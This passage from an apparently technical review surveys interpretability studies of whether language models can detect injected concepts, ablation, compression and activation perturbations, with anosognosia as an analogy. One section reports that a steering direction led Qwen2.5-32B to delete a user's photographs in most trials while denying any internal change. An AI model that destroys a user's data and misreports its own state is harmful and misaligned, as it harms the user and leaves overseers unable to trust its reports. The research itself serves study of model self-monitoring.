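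The 200 features that most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes" are called gates. A typical gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate responds just before an emphatic "no". Setting the gates back to their normal activity during injection trials cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

"Ablation" is a confusing word for this intervention, which removed the gates' response to the injection but not the gates themselves. The injection had turned the gates down, and the intervention turned them up again. Deleting the gates might well have had the opposite effect. When the researchers copied the turned-down gate activity into trials with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of them.

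The features that reduce the gates' activity, which the researchers call evidence carriers, are mostly in earlier layers. Each becomes more active as an injection gets stronger, and many respond only to certain concepts. For example, one that responds to geological terms is active for "granite". Resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the top-ranked gate. Resetting about 441,000 of them cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but the decline was gradual, and no small group of carriers accounted for much of it.

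The paper calls this a redundant representation, which is true only in a loose sense. If a thousand features each supply a thousandth of the evidence, removing one hardly matters, even though none is a duplicate of another. The carriers also weren't enough on their own, since copying the activity of all of them into trials without an injection made the model claim a detection only about 10.5% of the time.

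Resetting the 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes" also made no real difference to detection, and the researchers conclude that these features don't drive the decision. That may be right, but the name movers in GPT-2 Small likewise had large direct effects and a small total effect, in their case because of self-repair. The researchers did not check whether other parts of the model changed their output when the "Yes" features were reset.

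### Detecting a thought and naming it

Both interventions also affected the model's ability to name the concept.

| | Detection | Naming, when made to claim detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gates reset | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Evidence carriers reset | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removed about three-quarters of detection but only a fifth of naming. This is a single dissociation, and naming may just be harder to disrupt. Resetting the gates hurt detection slightly more than resetting the carriers did, but it hurt naming less. A single shared resource can't produce that crossover. However, the gap in detection is under four percentage points, with 1,000 trials in each condition, so this is only weak evidence against a shared resource.

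Other results suggest that detecting and naming are partly separate. Gemma3-27B was best at detecting injections made in its middle layers, but best at naming those made in its late layers. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models can detect an injection and still fail to name it, often falling back on a common guess such as "apple".

### Thirty-two heads together

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested attention on a much harder task. They showed each of three models ten labelled words and added a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the altered word or with "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer anything from its own writing. They used concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. Averaged over six ways of labelling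 the words, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

The researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last token of the prompt. For most heads, replacing that head's output alone with its output from a run without an injection made almost no difference to accuracy. The researchers then used optimisation to choose 32 heads jointly from the middle layers of each model. They chose one set to suppress reports and another to produce them, and about half the heads appear in both. They call these gate heads, which are different from the gate features in Gemma3-27B.

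| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: answers "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injection, gate heads set to their no-injection outputs: answers "none" | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| No injection: names a position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| No injection, gate heads set to their injection outputs: names a position | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

So the gate heads can both suppress a correct report and produce a false one. The few heads that did matter individually were in a single later layer: two in Qwen, one in Llama and two in Gemma. These "router heads" take information from the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to a different candidate, Qwen named that candidate in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%.

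Zou and colleagues then took a run with no injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another.

| Position the model named | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for the gate heads | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| The one used for the router heads | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
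| Each remaining position, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

When the models named a position, it was usually the one the router heads carried. But the router heads had little effect without the gate heads. In injection trials with the gate heads set to their no-injection outputs, the models answered "none" 54% to 76% of the time, even when the router heads carried a position. The roles of the two groups overlap somewhat, because resetting only the router heads also made "none" more common, raising it from 38% to 49% in Qwen.

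### Does one result explain the other?

Gemma3-27B may have similar groups of heads that the experimenters missed by ablating one attention layer at a time. This is plausible because the 32 gate heads in Gemma-3-12B, which suppress reports, are spread across eight layers, with no more than seven in any one layer.

But the tasks differ in whether they require attention to carry information to the answer. Zou and colleagues altered one earlier word and read the answer at the end of the prompt. Only attention can move information between tokens, so some heads had to be involved. In Lindsey's procedure, which the Gemma3-27B experiments build on, the vector is also present at the token where the answer begins, so the MLPs there can respond to it directly.

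The two studies also used different models and injected concepts at different depths. Zou and colleagues injected them in one of the first four layers, while the other group injected them at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma3-27B. In their ablations, both groups replaced a part's output with what it produces when there is no injection, rather than deleting the part. The important difference between these interventions is that one group replaced whole layers one at a time, and the other replaced a set of heads chosen for their joint effect.

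The success of the joint replacement also doesn't prove that the gate heads back one another up. Resetting all 32 raised "none" answers by 35 to 57 percentage points, or between one and two points per head. If each head contributed that much independently, replacing a single head would have very little effect, and replacing all of them would still have a large one. The heads would be redundant if the joint loss were larger than the sum of the single losses. The published figures don't allow that comparison, because the single-head tests measured correct positions and the joint tests measured "none" answers.

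A null result for single layers in Gemma3-27B could mean that attention plays no role in detection, or that its role is spread over many heads. The experiments on the smaller models show that the second explanation is realistic, but they can't show that it is true of Gemma3-27B.

### Damage that releases a report

In Gemma3-27B, removing a direction tied to refusal raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. This resembles the paradoxical facilitation seen in some brain-damaged patients. The researchers propose that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts, so the intact model often contains evidence of an injection but still answers "No".

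The figures also fit an even simpler explanation, that the removal only lowered the model's threshold for reporting an injection and didn't improve its evidence. Suppose the noise in that evidence is bell-shaped, with the same spread whether or not there is an injection. Detecting 63.8% of injections with 7.3% false alarms then corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. If the intact model had the same d′ but a threshold high enough that it detected only 10.8% of injections, it would raise a false alarm in about 0.1% of trials, which is hard to distinguish from none.

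In any experiment that removes part of a model and watches for a change in a self-report, the removal may change whether the model gives the report without changing the information behind it. A report may appear because the removed part had been suppressing it, or disappear because the damage made the model more likely to withhold it.

Making a model more ready to report can also improve one kind of self-report while harming another. The same researchers trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. But the model then caught only 16.1% of the replies that someone else had written in its name, down from 36.3%.

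### A push towards "yes"

If injecting a concept vector makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, the model will appear to detect injections without detecting anything. Victor Godet found signs of this in Mistral-22B, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Injection raised the score of "Yes" by similar amounts for the question about injected thoughts and for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

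Lindsey had anticipated the problem. He injected the same vectors into Claude Opus 4.1 while asking it unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. Godet himself later found that Mistral could detect injections better than chance in a task that did not require a yes-or-no answer.

The work on Gemma3-27B tested more specifically whether one direction in the residual stream makes the model say "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detects and injected the difference between their vectors, then injected the reverse. If one direction were responsible, reversing the vector should have made the model say "no", but in 23.3% of the pairs the model claimed detection both times.

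A push of this kind still seems to explain part of the effect. The researchers found the direction that separates the average detected concept from the average undetected one. When they swapped each detected concept's component along that direction for one from an undetected concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except that component lowered it to 44.4%, so both the direction and the rest of the vector matter.

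A general push towards "yes" could explain some of the increase in position reports in the ten-word task, because naming any position implies that something happened, but it can't explain how a model picks the right position. The gates in Gemma3-27B respond to "no" in all sorts of text, so they may also suppress "yes" after many questions unrelated to the model's own state. Asking unrelated questions while resetting the gates would test this.

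### A general sense that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suggest that models detect irregularities in general, whether in their activations or in the prompt. They added a condition that changed only the prompt, with instructions such as "You are obsessed with X." When the only choices were an injected thought or no interference, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma3-27B often reported an injected thought in this condition. When the models could also choose a manipulated prompt, neither reliably distinguished it from an injected thought. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported either kind of interference in any condition.

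A model is wrong about itself if it reports that its activations were tampered with when only the text was changed. But telling a model that it is obsessed with bread probably makes its activations represent bread more strongly, much as an injection does. The model could detect that state correctly and still be wrong about what caused it.

Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size as their concept vectors. The models then named a position about as often as they did with no injection, and each model named the right one in less than 7% of trials. This is evidence against a detector that responds to any large disturbance. It doesn't rule out one that responds to out-of-place meanings, because a random vector may mean nothing to the model. Lindsey found that random vectors triggered detection in Opus 4.1 in 9 of 100 trials, but only at a much greater strength. He lists anomaly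 detection as one possible mechanism for his results.

The remaining disagreement is largely about what introspection requires. Singh and colleagues say it requires a second-order process, meaning a computation about another of the model's computations that can fail separately from it. They think the circuit in Gemma3-27B could equally be a first-order anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly inside oneself counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the state into words. The ablations show that the report passes through certain parts, but they can't settle this disagreement, because a gate that opens for out-of-place meanings would produce the same results whether or not anything in the model represents the state as its own.

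Singh and colleagues also criticise experiments in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to predict the next label. The model may succeed without access to its internal state. In one version of the task, simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did about as well as the models. In another, the labels still came from the activations but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always guessing the most common label. If a model can work out a label from the text, damaging the activations that define the label may not change its answer.

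### A path around the state

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett describe another way a model can give an accurate report without introspection, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention causes both an internal state and a report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Naming an injected concept could well work this way, since adding a "bread" vector late in a model can make it say "bread" directly. This is one reason the experiments on Gemma3-27B concentrated on whether the model detects an injection. Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against a bypass, because a "bread" vector isn't directly connected to the idea of having been injected.

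The results on gates and carriers trace part of the route from the injection to the answer. In the smaller models, the gate heads could block a report even when the router heads already carried a position, which is evidence against a direct translation from the disturbance to a label. Neither result shows that every route passes through the state the model is describing. With the gates reset, Gemma3-27B still detected 10.1% of injections by some other means.

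An ablation can create a similar bypass. If the heads that a model needs to tell a story also help produce the word "Yes", removing them changes both its storytelling and its report, and the new report can be right by accident.

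## Can a patient or a model fail to notice its own damage?

Some people with a paralysed arm insist that it works normally. The neurologist Joseph Babinski described such patients in 1914 and named their condition anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own deficit. The best-studied form is unawareness of hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), usually after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, report that it affects 20% to 30% of patients with right-hemisphere strokes. *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives a figure of 10% to 18% for acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. Both figures are rough because the condition is often temporary and has no standard test.

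When a doctor asks them to clap, some of these patients say they have clapped, even though the doctor can see that one arm did not move. The loss of movement is therefore certain, and the only question is why the patient's report did not change. In the Cinderella experiment, it was also unclear whether the damage had destroyed the model's knowledge of the story.

### Why might a patient not know?

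A stroke that paralyses an arm can also remove feeling from it, and many patients have neglect, which is inattention to one side of space. Patients who neither feel nor attend to the arm may fail to notice the paralysis because they have little evidence that the arm didn't move. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* lists both this explanation and a psychological one, in which the patient unconsciously denies the paralysis to avoid distress.

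Neglect can't fully explain anosognosia, because each can occur without the other. The severity of the paralysis doesn't explain it either. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 unaware patients with 15 aware ones, and the groups' arm strength averaged 0.09 and 0.08 out of 5. They also scored alike on most other tests, though the unaware patients did somewhat worse on one test of neglect.

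A second explanation is that the brain's system for monitoring movement is damaged. When a healthy person moves, the brain predicts the sensations that should follow and compares them with the ones that arrive. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* notes that most current theories of anosognosia start from this comparison. If it fails, nothing corrects the prediction, and the patient may mistake an intended movement for a real one. In an earlier experiment cited by Kirsch and colleagues, patients had the illusion that their paralysed arm moved when they planned to move it themselves, but not when they expected someone else to move it. Any numbness in the arm would be the same in both cases, so this result favours the damaged monitor explanation.

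The third explanation is that the patient's self-image is out of date. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* describes the Cognitive Awareness Model, which has a store of knowledge about one's abilities, a comparator that checks the store against current performance, and a process that revises the store. If revision fails, a patient can notice a mistake as it happens and still believe that nothing is wrong. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* applies this idea to people with Alzheimer's disease, who are often unaware of their failing memory.

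Different patients may need different explanations. *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018) contrasts patients who admit their paralysis after trying and failing to clap with patients who claim to have clapped. The first group may have been relying on memories of their bodies, while the second seem to have lost the monitor that would detect the failure. More than one explanation can also apply to the same patient. Kirsch and colleagues asked patients to predict whether they could perform two-handed actions, had them try, and then asked how the attempt had gone and whether they could perform them in future. Neglect seemed to affect how much a failed attempt changed patients' predictions, but not whether they noticed the failure.

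Researchers looking for one responsible brain region have reached conflicting answers, including the premotor cortex and the insula. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, instead attribute the condition to broken connections. On this view, information about the paralysis may exist in one part of the brain but fail to reach the parts that would use it.

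### Knowing in one way and not in another

Anosognosia is often selective. According to *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a patient may be unaware of one deficit but aware of others. Bottini and colleagues cite patients who are unaware of paralysis in one limb but aware of it in another, and others who know about their paralysis but not their loss of feeling, or the reverse. A general loss of insight would not produce this pattern.

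Patients' behaviour can also conflict with what they say. Patients who deny their paralysis rarely object to staying in bed. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* reports that some of these patients are aware of their deficit from a third-person perspective but not from a first-person one.

Video gives patients that outside perspective. In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues showed one patient a recording of the patient's own attempts to move, and the patient immediately regained awareness of the paralysis and kept it. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* describes two further successes, 15 and 89 days after a stroke. Another patient improved dramatically and then relapsed. Kim and colleagues found only nine treatment studies of any kind, none of them a randomised trial and none with more than eight patients. Natural recovery could explain some slow improvements,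 but probably not an immediate one. The patients who improved could evidently understand evidence of their paralysis when they saw it from outside, so the problem was probably in how that evidence normally reached their judgement.

### Compression degrades the whole model

Izawa and colleagues looked for something similar in language models. They used quantization, a form of compression, to cut the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B from 16 bits to 8 and 4. If a group of weights ranges from −1 to 1, eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, so rounding to the nearest moves a weight by at most 0.004. Four bits allow only 16, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067. Izawa and colleagues used simple rounding and two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, that also use sample text to limit the harm.

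This is degradation, which differs from ablation because every attention head and neuron is still present but slightly inexact. The experiment therefore can't show which part a self-report depends on. It also leaves no intact part to take over from a damaged one, because any backup or monitor inside the model is inexact too. Gupta and colleagues degraded only ten heads in Pythia-410M, which is closer to a lesion.

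Compression also did much less harm in some cases than in others. The table shows scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

| Model | 16-bit score | Change with GPTQ, 8-bit | Change with GPTQ, 4-bit | Largest loss at 4 bits, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 |
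| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −43.3 |

An 8-bit GPTQ model's report that it has lost no ability is therefore nearly accurate. The report is false only if it denies that the model was altered. Qwen3-32B, which lost well over half its score after simple rounding to 4 bits, is the best parallel to a paralysed patient.

### What the compressed models answered

The researchers asked each model whether it had any internal modification, in addition to the questions about quantization and bit-width. Each question had 240 versions, with the options in different orders. In every question except the one about bit-width, the researchers told the models that an alteration was as likely as not. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

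The answers hardly changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The 4-bit answers also varied too much between compression methods to show a consistent trend. Izawa and colleagues think the changes at 4 bits came from general damage to performance. Even the 16-bit models did not reliably describe themselves correctly.

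As a counterpart to the video, the experiment showed each model one of its own answers to an ordinary question before asking it to judge its condition, but this did not help. The comparison with patients is loose, because a film of a motionless arm is plain evidence of paralysis, while the models' text contained almost no evidence of their condition. A probe trained on the 16-bit model's activations as it processed text from all three versions identified the source less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

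The probe on the compressed models' own activations was almost perfectly accurate after the first compressed layer and stayed above 80% through the last layer. The trace was more in the direction of the activation vectors than in their length, since accuracy from length alone never rose much above 60%.

The probe had an advantage over the model, however. It had learned from 2,100 questions run through all three versions, so it had examples of uncompressed activations. A compressed model has only its own activations, with no stored record of the original ones to compare them with.

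### Learning the trace without learning about compression

Izawa and colleagues then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, and attached it to the 16-, 8- and 4-bit GPTQ versions of each model. The prompts were identical for all three versions, so only differences inside the model could indicate the right answer. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and ended at 100%, including on wordings not in the training set. Accuracy never rose above chance in a control that used three identical 16-bit models under different labels.

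But the adapter failed on other compression methods. Models compressed to 8 bits with AWQ or simple rounding answered "16-bit" every time. Even within GPTQ, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers changed the number of weights that share a scale. Training on GPTQ and AWQ together did not solve the problem. The adapter also made the 16-bit versions more likely to call themselves abnormal or quantized. It apparently linked particular traces to particular labels without giving the models a general way to detect their loss of precision.

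Training on text worked only when the models could compare text from all three versions. Models trained to classify a single text reached 35% to 39% accuracy. When they had to pick out a given version's text from all three, they reached 61% to 63%, mostly because the 4-bit text stood out.

### A change to one place in the computation

Other experiments alter a model's activations during one run, as Lindsey's concept injection does. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had changed. He compared their replies with those from sham runs, in which nothing had changed. As a second control, he used random perturbations, scaled where possible to disturb the model's next-word probabilities as much as the main intervention did. Without this control, a model that detects any disturbance could seem to recognise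 a specific one.

The main test used 11,216 pairs of runs, one altered and one sham, across two of the models. Altered runs ranked above shams 50.07% of the time when ordered by how strongly the model reported a change, and chance is 50%. Yet probes distinguished altered runs from shams with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral-7B, and made no errors at the later layers tested. After training on 400 altered runs and 400 shams, Qwen2.5-7B reported all 100 new alterations of the same kind and gave no false alarms on 100 shams.

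Some of the controls were weaker than intended. The random perturbation had the right impact only in Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral-7B it was about 40% too strong, and in the other six models Ferrara matched only its size. Qwen2.5-7B also gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, which scores exactly 50% and could hide a shift in the logits. Its stated confidence was lower after a real alteration, which gave a score of 64.7%, but this doesn't necessarily show detection, because a disturbance that makes every answer less certain would have the same effect.

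Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, obtained much better reports. They disturbed the activations for one sentence, usually at every layer, in eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They either added random noise or applied dropout, a kind of scattered ablation that zeroes each number in a component's output with probability $p$ and divides the rest by $1-p$ to keep the average the same.

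When the researchers showed two sentences and asked which one they had disturbed, every model reached about 80% accuracy or better at suitable strengths, and most reached 100%. They then showed a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "Yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings that still left simple reading intact, most models answered "Yes" at least 66% of the time after dropout and at least 96% after noise. The same disturbances rarely made the models say that an English sentence was in French, so they did not push the models towards "Yes" in general.

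Two of the models could distinguish the kinds of disturbance without examples. When Qwen3-32B had to choose between "masking" and "jitter", it correctly identified noise in up to 86.7% of cases. None of 50 unrelated label pairs, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

A trace that goes unread may still have an effect. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a direction in the residual stream that other researchers had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. He added this direction while three models, some with adapters from the earlier work, read a neutral task and wrote an answer, and then asked what had changed.

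Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. A probe at the point where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and after training, most of the models reported the state perfectly. The direction also affected what Qwen2.5-32B did. When one button deleted the user's photographs and another turned on a lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

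"Pain" may be the wrong word for what the direction does. When Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences ending in "I feel:", the direction made it write about guilt and worthlessness, but never about physical pain. That could explain why a model didn't choose the label "pain", but not why Qwen2.5-32B, without its adapter, reported that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports, nearly all of them from altered runs or their transcripts.

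Leaving the direction on during the question made little difference at the usual strength, and the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain 37.8% of the time. But it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else, so the direction was affecting its judgements about emotion in general.

In the most telling comparison, the models were no longer under the direction's influence and read only the altered answers. They named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials at the higher strength when asked about their own state. When the same answers were presented as someone else's writing and the models were asked about the tone, they found pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on the model. This resembles the patients who recognise from outside a deficit that they deny in themselves.

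### Why detection succeeds in one setup and fails in another

All four studies tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The model could locate dropout and noise, was worse at identifying whether a single sentence had been disturbed, and gave almost no useful reports about compression, altered activations or pain. Differences in experimental setup must therefore account for much of the disagreement between the studies.

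A choice between two sentences gives the model something normal to compare with the disturbed part and removes the option of answering that nothing happened. Olmo3.1-32B located disturbances very accurately but rarely answered "Yes" when asked about one sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues traced this to later stages of training, which had not reduced the model's sensitivity but had made it answer "No" more often to any question without a clear answer, such as whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. Compression leaves the model nothing normal to compare, because it affects every word in the same way.

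How well a model detects a change also depends on the layer where it is made. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one they had altered. It was right in 89.6% of trials when they made the change at the first layer, and in 37.7% when they made it six layers later at the same strength relative to the model's normal activity. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise got slightly better results from disturbing only the first third of the layers than from disturbing them all. This may be because an early change has more layers in which to spread to the parts that produce the answer. Ferrara's main tests made the change at layer 16 or later.

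Rubin and colleagues also show that a successful probe can be weak evidence that a model notices its own damage. Early in training, a probe located the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy while the model's own answers were no better than chance. In a version with random, untrained weights, the probe's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with about 11% by chance. An untrained network can't report anything, so the trace a probe reads may be one that appears in any network whose activations are changed.

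### What an unread trace says about "I am intact"

Suppose a model says "I am intact" both before and after an ablation, and a probe finds a clear trace of the damage in its last layers. The first statement was true, but it didn't depend on the model's condition, and the second is false. This is independence, at least for this trace. Redundancy and self-repair explain it poorly because both assume that the report originally depended on the model's condition. Self-repair may have restored the model's other answers, but it hasn't erased the evidence of damage.

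That conclusion holds only if the trace has no influence on the report. In Olmo3.1-32B, the trace did influence the report, but a bias against answering "Yes" hid the effect. An experimenter should therefore check the logits of both answers, or make the model choose between two options, before concluding that a trace has no influence.

Even if a model's answer to one question about itself doesn't depend on the damage, its answers to other questions might. A model may be unable to tell that anyone has altered it and still become less likely to claim that it knows a story it has lost. Patients can likewise be unaware of one deficit and aware of another. The loss of an ability may leave evidence that is easier for a model to use than a slight change in every activation.

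The evidence doesn't justify calling such a model anosognosic. Before the stroke, a patient could presumably have noticed a paralysed arm, whereas Izawa and colleagues suspect that language models never developed the circuits to notice compression. To show that damage had broken a monitor, an experimenter would have to start with a model that reports alterations correctly, then find an ablation that stops it from doing so. The trained models of Izawa and Ferrara could be used for this, but only for alterations like those in their training.

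## Which experiments separate independence, redundancy and self-repair?

If a self-report survives the loss of one part, the explanation could be independence, redundancy or self-repair, or the model could give the same answer whatever its condition. These explanations predict different results when the experimenter removes a second part, or stops the second part from responding to the loss of the first.

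### Four explanations, four interventions

Suppose a report has strength $R$, and two parts of the model, $a$ and $b$, may contribute to it. In the intact model, $a = 1$ and $R = 1$. Removing a part sets its value to 0. Freezing $b$ holds it at its value in the intact model.

| Explanation | Rule | Remove $a$ | Remove $b$ | Remove both | Remove $a$, freeze $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | $R = b$, with $b = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
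| Redundancy | $R = \min(1, a + b)$, with $b = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-repair | $R = a + b$, with $b = 1 - a$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed answer | $R = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the self-repair row, $b = 1 - 1 = 0$ in the intact model, so $a$ supplies the whole report. Removing $a$ raises $b$ to 1, and the report survives. If the experimenter removes $a$ but freezes $b$ at 0, nothing supplies the report and it fails. Under redundancy, $b$ is already 1 in the intact model, so the report survives when the experimenter removes $a$ and freezes $b$ at 1.

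Removing $a$ alone gives the same result in every row. Removing $b$ alone identifies independence, removing both identifies the fixed answer, and only freezing separates redundancy from self-repair.

Joint removal alone does not test for redundancy, because it also brings the report to 0 under independence, where $a$ contributes nothing. It is more informative to compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. Under independence, the joint loss is 1 and the separate losses are 0 and 1, so the sum equals the joint loss. Under both redundancy and self-repair, the joint loss is 1 and the separate losses are both 0.

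### Why real models give fractions

No real circuit has yet produced a row of only ones and zeros. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion task, let $a$ be the three name movers and $b$ the eight known backups. In measurements by Gong and colleagues, the model kept 0.89 of its intact lead of 2.57 logits with the name movers removed, 0.88 with the backups removed, 0.49 with both removed, and 0.67 with the name movers removed and the backups frozen.

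The first two figures are close to 1, as both redundancy and self-repair predict. The third is well above 0 because other heads also affect the lead. The last lies between the predictions of redundancy and self-repair, which is reasonable for backups that were already contributing before the damage, since freezing them holds their contribution at that level.

Averaging over questions can also produce fractions. If a report is independent of $a$ on half the questions and self-repairing on the other half, the four averages are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. These averages could be mistaken for a mixture of mechanisms within every answer, although each answer follows one rule exactly. Experimenters should therefore check the results for each question before interpreting an average.

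### A procedure

An experiment on one part of a model and one kind of self-report could run as follows.

1. Show that the intact model's report tracks the fact. For example, train the model on an invented fairy tale and check that its answer about that tale changes from "No" to "Yes", while its answers about other invented tales stay "No".
2. Show that the ablation changed something. If the damaged model answers questions about the plot as well as before, and predicts ordinary text as well as before, the unchanged report is uninformative.
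3. Record the logits of "Yes" and "No" as well as the chosen word, so that a report can count as weakened before it flips.
4. Turn the part down in steps instead of only deleting it. In the self-repair example, $R$ stays at 1 throughout, but $b$ rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 as $a$ falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0. With $b$ frozen, $R$ falls in step with $a$.
5. Remove the part together with candidates for its backup, and compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses.
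6. Remove the part again with later parts frozen at their intact outputs.

Steps 4 and 5 also work together. In three of their four models, Ahmad and colleagues found two core neurons carrying the same true-or-false signal. Weakening both changed the later parts' contributions more than weakening either one. At low doses, the change was larger than the sum of the two separate changes. Their explanation is that weakening only one neuron leaves the other still carrying some of the signal.

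For step 6, Gong and colleagues define the repair done by a part $u$ after the removal of a set $S$ as

$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(S \text{ removed}) - m(S \text{ removed},\ u \text{ frozen}),$$

where $m$ is the model's lead for the right answer. For the known backups this is $2.29 - 1.72 = 0.57$ logits. Freezing can do harm of its own, because it inserts an output that belongs to an undamaged model into a damaged one. A control is therefore necessary. Freezing eight random heads cost 0.27 logits on average, but with a spread of 0.37. With so much variation, a single random set could easily have matched the known backups, so the comparison needs many sets.

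Freezing is also easier with one-word answers, because the frozen values come from the intact model's run on the same text. Once the damaged model writes a different word, the two runs contain different text and the frozen values no longer apply.

### A correct report can follow the prompt

Correct answers alone do not complete step 1, as *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) shows with a short proof. When a model's internal state is fixed, it gives each possible answer to a prompt with some frequency. A second mechanism could ignore the state and draw its answers at random with the same frequencies for every prompt. No number of questions about that one state would distinguish the two. The experimenter has to vary the state and the prompt separately, holding the other fixed each time.

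The paper tests the second kind of change in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The experimenters made vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm, added them to the models' activations, and collected the answers. They then asked each model, with no vector added, to predict how it would answer with a named vector added. Some prompts included four example answers produced with the wrong emotion. The score is the prediction's overlap in vocabulary with the wrong emotion's answer, minus its overlap with the right emotion's answer.

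| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| An answer actually produced with the right emotion | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The examples moved every model's reports towards the wrong emotion, but the largest shift, in Llama, was only about 14% of the possible range. When the models first had to label the examples, correctly, as coming from a different emotion, the shift nearly disappeared. A false label brought it back in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen.

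This is weaker evidence about introspection than the title suggests. The models answered a hypothetical question while the emotion vector was absent, so they had no such state to read. A model might follow examples when it has no other information, but still report a state when one is present. The same check is easy to apply to the Cinderella question. An experimenter could precede it with three questions about obscure stories, each answered "No". If the intact model then denies knowing Cinderella, its earlier "Yes" depended partly on the prompt, and an ablation experiment on that "Yes" would be hard to interpret.

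### The backup nobody has found

Independence is the hardest of the explanations to establish, because an undiscovered backup can imitate it perfectly. Suppose a report needs $b$ and also needs either $a$ or a third part, $c$, that the experimenter has not noticed:

$$R = b \times \max(a, c), \qquad a = b = c = 1.$$

Removing $a$ leaves $R$ at 1, as does removing $a$ with $b$ frozen. Removing $b$ gives 0, as does removing both $a$ and $b$. These four results match the independence row, even though the intact report uses $a$. Only removing $a$ and $c$ together would reveal this use.

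Testing every combination of heads is impractical. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Llama-2-13B-chat's 1,600 heads form about 1.3 million pairs and 681 million triples, and a report with three backups could survive the removal of any of them. Examining the intact model doesn't reliably identify backups either, because a dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant part on the usual single-part measurements.

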